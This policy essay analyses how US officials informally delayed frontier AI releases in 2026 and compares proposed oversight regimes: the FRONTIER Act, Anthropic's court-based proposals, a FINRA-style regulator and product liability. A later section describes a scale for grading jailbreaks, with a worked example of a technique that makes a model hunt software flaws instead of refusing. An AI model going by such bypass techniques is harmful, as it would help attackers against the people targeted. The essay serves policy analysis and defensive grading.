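Large developers may not mind the lack of procedure as much as their complaints suggest. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that they gain from a system that depends on access to officials, because smaller rivals have less access. The article also predicts that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that no statute authorized. If so, officials can achieve by request what they could not have imposed as a general rule.

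### What the two sides learn by talking

*Regulatory Conversations* (Black 2002) studies how the people involved in regulation talk to each other, including the ideas that the meaning of words depends on their context and that people coordinate by developing a shared way of using them. A developer can learn very little from a written phrase such as "adequate safeguards". After two weeks of tests and meetings, OpenAI presumably knew which weaknesses worried officials and which they would accept. Altman said of the process, "We understand it and know how to go with it better."

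The talks had therefore produced something like a rule, but only the participants knew it. *Regulatory Interpretation* (2010) contrasts this conversational way of finding a rule's meaning with a "constructive" one, based on the work of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which looks for the reading that best serves the rule's purpose. A developer that had not taken part in the talks could argue about a rule's purpose only if the rule had been published.

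Black also discusses how language is tied to power and how people fight over meanings. The quarrel about the "green light" is an example. If the government approved GPT-5.6, it shares the blame for whatever the model does next and is running the kind of licensing scheme that its own order disclaims. Otherwise, OpenAI alone is responsible.

### Persuasion and coercion in *NRA v. Vullo*

The US Constitution limits how hard officials can press private companies, at least where speech is involved. The main recent ruling is the US Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises insurers, and her investigators had found violations in policies offered to members of the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she then told Lloyd's of London her agency would be less interested in other violations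 if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA and later paid a $5 million fine.

The Court had to decide only whether the alleged conduct, if proved, would break the law, and all nine justices agreed that it would. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but she may not say or do anything that a reasonable listener would understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's powers, what she said and how the listener reacted. The Congressional Research Service also lists whether she referred to adverse consequences. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, and the illegality of the insurance policies did not excuse Vullo's alleged coercion.

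Part of this test would favour a developer in OpenAI's position. Lutnick could restrict GPT-5.6 and had just restricted a competitor's model. In a 1963 case about a state commission that blacklisted books, the Court found that compliance was not voluntary even though the commission could not impose penalties itself. However, no report quotes Lutnick naming a penalty, and Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth".

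The requirement that officials aim at speech is a much bigger obstacle. The administration was worried about attacks on computers, and Stan (2026) observes in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the involvement of these two offices suggests a concern with cybersecurity rather than content. OpenAI could argue that a model's answers are speech, but a court might reply that the government was concerned with what the model could do to a computer network, regardless of the opinions it expressed.

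The case would be far stronger if officials had demanded different answers about an election, or had delayed the model because Altman criticised the president. Noble and McSherry (2026) argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the Pentagon's separate actions against Anthropic were unconstitutional. A retaliation claim like theirs is closer to *Vullo* than a dispute about hacking is.

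Even a good legal claim may bring little relief to a developer facing a two-week delay, because litigation can take years. The reference entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records that an appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025, seven years after the events.

### Why a company agrees to a request it thinks is wrong

Suppose officials ask a developer to delay the release of a new model by three weeks, and the developer is confident that the model is safe. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the delay would cost $90 million in lost sales, and a forced withdrawal after launch would cost $600 million. The developer estimates the chance of a forced withdrawal at 20% if it refuses and 2% if it agrees.

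Agreeing has an expected cost of $90 million plus 2% of $600 million, or $102 million. Refusing has an expected cost of 20% of $600 million, or $120 million. The developer agrees because it expects to save $18 million, although it still thinks the request is unjustified.

In general, a company that cares only about expected cost agrees if

*D* < (*r* − *a*) × *W*

where *D* is the cost of the delay, *W* is the cost of a withdrawal, and *r* and *a* are the chances of a withdrawal if it refuses or agrees. Here the right-hand side is $108 million. At $30 million a week, officials could obtain a delay of about three and a half weeks, but not four.

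The result depends heavily on how likely the developer thinks officials are to act:

| Chance of withdrawal after a refusal | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of agreeing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | $102 million | Refuse |
| 20% | $120 million | $102 million | Agree |
| 40% | $240 million | $102 million | Agree |

A developer might have chosen 5% in May 2026, before the government had used export controls against any particular frontier model. After the Fable suspension, 20% would not seem too high. Officials can therefore change one company's answer by acting against another, without giving the first company any better reasons.

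The formula leaves out how dangerous the model is, so under it a developer would give the same answer to a sensible request and a foolish one if it expected the same consequences for refusing. But good reasons might persuade a developer to wait even at 5%, because it does not want its product to cause harm either.

The example also treats the request as a single event. If agreeing once leads officials to ask for the same delay on the next three models, the cost of the delays rises to $360 million, and refusing the first request looks much better. The risk of repeat requests may be why OpenAI agreed to the preview and objected to it in the same announcement.

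### What companies may stop disclosing

Fear of a request can also affect what a developer tells officials beforehand. Suppose the same developer has an ambiguous test result that it has no legal duty to report. Mentioning it in a briefing would raise the chance of a three-week delay from 10% to 50%, at an expected cost of $36 million. If the developer keeps quiet, somebody else may discover the problem after launch. If that risk adds five percentage points to the chance of a forced withdrawal, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $30 million, slightly less than mentioning the result. If it adds ten points, the expected cost is $60 million and the developer should tell officials.

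On these numbers, companies withhold the problems that officials are least likely to find on their own, which are the ones a voluntary briefing is most useful for revealing.

There is some evidence that developers fear the White House's reaction. PYMNTS reports that industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. An adviser to leading developers said the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted in a blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware that unexplained export controls would make companies release models more slowly.

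Neither shows that a developer has concealed a test result. On the day the preview began, OpenAI disclosed that Sol had found bugs in two browsers. By then it had little reason to hide this result, because officials had already seen what the model could do and made their request.

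## Proposals for predictable oversight of frontier releases

When export controls forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, no published rule specified what would justify suspending a model or how its developer could contest the decision. The Center for AI Safety predicted in *AISN #75* that such interventions would become more frequent as AI systems grew more powerful. In July, 15 policy and safety leaders signed a letter asking for a rules-based process. Proposals since June differ mainly on who should be able to stop a release, and whether anyone should be able to do so before a model has caused harm.

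### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. It grew out of one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

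The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company's duties increase with its size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

| Developer | Size, measured over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and have an outside audit every year |
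| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The verifier could see the company's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon go out of date.

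Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with a new finding.

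Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal court in Washington. A developer that defied an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

Critics of fixed procedures worry that they are too slow for a dangerous model. If a model is helping attackers break into hospital computers, a week's notice allows another week of attacks. The bill addresses this by letting the Secretary skip the notice, and the developer's chance to fix the problem, when the risk is too imminent to allow them. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends heavily on how officials read "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending". An official in a hurry might use the exception every time, which would leave the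 developer protected mostly by the hearing and the 45-day limit.

Some supporters of regulation doubt that the bill would work in practice. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that the June draft gave the job of licensing verifiers to the director of CAISI, the existing testing body. The July bill gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that this will produce an "unprepared, underpowered office".

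The bill has three Republican and two Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It does not seem to have advanced by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The January House bill to extend export controls to remote access would work in the opposite direction, by giving the power used against Fable a firmer legal basis.

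### Anthropic's case for going to court

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argues that publishing test results is not enough and that governments need some way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. This power would apply to Anthropic itself, which proposes several ways to limit it.

Under one option, an agency could act only if reports or evaluations were missing, if an evaluator lacked independence, qualifications, or enough time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Officials could not act on their own view of the danger. Another option would require the agency to sue for any remedy, but in an emergency it could impose a temporary restriction, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

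Anthropic made a more specific proposal on 15 October in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had set up a working group on strengthening the state's AI safety laws. Stanciuc (2026) describes the proposal in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*. Independent evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if catastrophic harm seemed near. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. In a letter to Newsom five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders.

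The day after Anthropic's letter, Politico published a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

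Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the text does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition, but the wording favours the developer.

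The draft is also weaker than Anthropic's own framework. In June the company warned against "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in important cases. Under the October draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

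Hashim thinks the draft shows a company protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it. That is plausible, but the fear of arbitrary action can still be reasonable. Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough", and the company has promised to rewrite it. Anthropic also hinted that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

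### A regulator modelled on Wall Street's

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in a July essay for an industry standards group to address the risks of advanced AI, and then took the idea to the White House. By mid-August officials were presenting a version of it to President Trump and companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026). Under the proposal, an independent body would review advanced models before their public release.

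The model for this body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The comparison is loose, because FINRA does not approve individual financial products before firms launch them. The model probably appeals because such a body could pay for scarce experts and change its rules faster than Congress changes a law.

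A senior White House official said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made clear that he opposed the plan when Trump called him in the week of 17 August. Another person familiar with the call said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan altogether, and was more concerned that appointees share the administration's relaxed approach to regulation. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg wrote that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China.

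A month is a long time in this industry, but the lack of a regulator has also caused delays. Fable was unavailable for more than two weeks, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to selected partners for 13 days. Neither company could plan for the delay. A fixed two-week review might therefore be less disruptive than an unpredictable one of the same length, though a slow or understaffed regulator could easily take longer.

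A stronger objection is that an approval system favours large firms. They can pay lawyers and testers, and in a self-regulating industry they would help write the rules that their smaller competitors must follow. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer by exempting most companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that tying the duties to heavy research spending lets smaller innovators build products instead of dealing with red tape. This works as long as dangerous models remain expensive to train. If a small laboratory can one day train one cheaply, it will be exempt from the duties despite the danger.

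In early September officials were still considering the regulator. The safety accord that six companies signed later that month relies on auditors they hire themselves.

### Liability instead of approval

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's science and technology council, does not want a new regulator or an approval process. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about slowing frontier model development. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told them they were free to do so and should stop asking for anything in return. He accused companies of wanting a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and of demanding an approval process that would replace product liability.

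Under product liability, a company pays for the damage its defective product causes. Suppose a developer releases a model with a faulty safeguard, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, and the developer pays if the court finds that the fault caused the loss. Sacks thinks the risk of such lawsuits, together with pressure from customers, already makes developers careful. If oversight relied on these pressures, developers would not have to wait for an official, and no official could favour one developer over another.

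From 9 December 2026, the EU will make such claims easier by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability. A victim will have to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not negligence. The EU combines liability with oversight, as its AI Office can also restrict or recall a general-purpose model.

The obvious weakness of liability is that it applies only after harm. Sacks's supporters can reply that companies think about lawsuits before they launch, and that an insurer would want to see the safeguards first. This reply is persuasive for frequent harms of moderate size, but much less so for a rare catastrophe. Payment cannot bring back the dead, and a company that causes $500 billion in damage would go bankrupt long before paying it all, so the amount it could not pay would not deter it. The hospital might also struggle to prove that the harm was due to the model and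 not the criminal's own skill.

Liability and oversight can coexist. Anthropic's June framework says that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from claims under state law, so Sacks's charge that oversight would replace liability does not apply to that proposal.

### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

Each of these systems requires someone to decide how dangerous a model or flaw is. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a technique that bypassed some of Fable's safeguards was trivial or serious. When the controls ended, Anthropic said governments had no agreed standard for when to act on such a finding, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

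The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic published soon afterwards, runs from CJS-0, for findings of no more than informational interest, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
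- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model search for a type of software flaw when it should refuse. The technique works on many programs after two or three attempts, and the researcher has told only the developer. Other public models can find most of the same flaws, but more slowly and with more false alarms. The example assumes all four scores run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

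| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because other models find most of these flaws | 2, because the technique saves experts a lot of time |
| Breadth | Not scored | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | 3 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 1 |
| Result | CJS-0 | 8 points out of 16 |

The two assessors agree on the facts but differ over whether doing a familiar job faster counts as a new capability. That judgment decides whether the other three scores matter. The June dispute was similar. Anthropic's tests point towards CJS-0, because other models found the same vulnerabilities. Officials who feared that the method might unlock something worse would have had to find evidence of it or use the discretion to raise the level.

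The score also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have scored high, while the same behaviour today scores zero because every scanner detects it. This makes sense if the purpose is to measure what an attacker gains, but it means each jailbreak looks less serious as more companies release powerful models, even if the total danger is growing.

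A scale is only useful if people report jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable because anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. But the programme doesn't pay for findings and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

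Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, had proposed a later version. It is a rating system in the style of CVSS, the scale security teams already use for ordinary software flaws. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four points.

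*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would make the government responsible for measuring AI hazards. National laboratories, health agencies and security agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards, as is already the case for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would be liable.

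Developers could game published levels, though officials can make this harder by keeping the test questions secret. Resident examiners would also help, because they would see how a company prepared for a test. Thresholds based on training compute are harder to protect from gaming, since a developer can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under 10^26. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, even if training became more efficient. Anthropic's framework starts from a lower figure, 10^25, and suggests adding a threshold based on what models can do.

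### The proposals applied to June 2026

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would have changed the events of 12 June most directly:

| | What happened | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A phone call that afternoon, by Anthropic's account | Required, unless the risk was too imminent | A petition to a court |
| Reasons | A "national security threat", with no written details | A written basis and conditions for lifting the order | A detailed case in the petition |
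| Time to respond | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | A chance to fix the problem, with the same exception | Until the judge ruled |
| Deciding body | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge |
| Appeal | No set procedure, and little prospect of court review | A quick hearing, then a federal court | Presumably a higher federal court |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the same official would have made the decision, and the suspension might have lasted longer, since a provisional order issued on 12 June could have run until 27 July, whereas the government lifted the controls on 30 June. But Anthropic would have known from the first day what it had to do to get Fable back, instead of finding out through two weeks of negotiations.

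Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would also have needed to find a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. On the public evidence, Amazon's report of a few vulnerabilities and one piece of exploit code would have been a weak basis for that finding. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have only partly supported Anthropic's best argument, that other models could do the same. The Act counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But its exemption for public information applies only if people can get the information from something other than a foundation model, so Anthropic's tests of eight other AI models, five of them its own, would not have been enough for the exemption.

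The bill makes section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick could have tried to avoid section 8 by saying that his concern was foreign access, which is what export controls are for. A court would then have had to decide whether his real concern was foreign access or catastrophic risk.

If Anthropic's draft had been in force, Fable would probably have stayed online over the weekend while a judge read the evidence. That would have spared customers a needless outage if Anthropic was right about the bypass, but it would have given attackers several more days with the model if the officials were right.

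California's attorney general could have brought a separate case under Anthropic's proposal to Newsom, but a state law could not have stopped the Commerce Department from acting. A severity score might have given officials and Anthropic a common subject to discuss in their calls on Friday, though it would not have been binding. Published rules of the kind the July letter requested would have let Anthropic check its plans for compliance before the launch, and would have determined whether it also got a hearing.

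A regulator modelled on FINRA would have reviewed Fable before 9 June and might have given Anthropic a written result to show Lutnick. Brokerage firms can appeal FINRA's penalties to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a court. An AI regulator might have allowed similar appeals, but only against its own decisions. Under Sacks's approach, nobody would have reviewed the model before launch, and Anthropic would have faced claims from anyone it harmed. Lutnick could have sent the same letter under either system unless Congress had also limited export controls.
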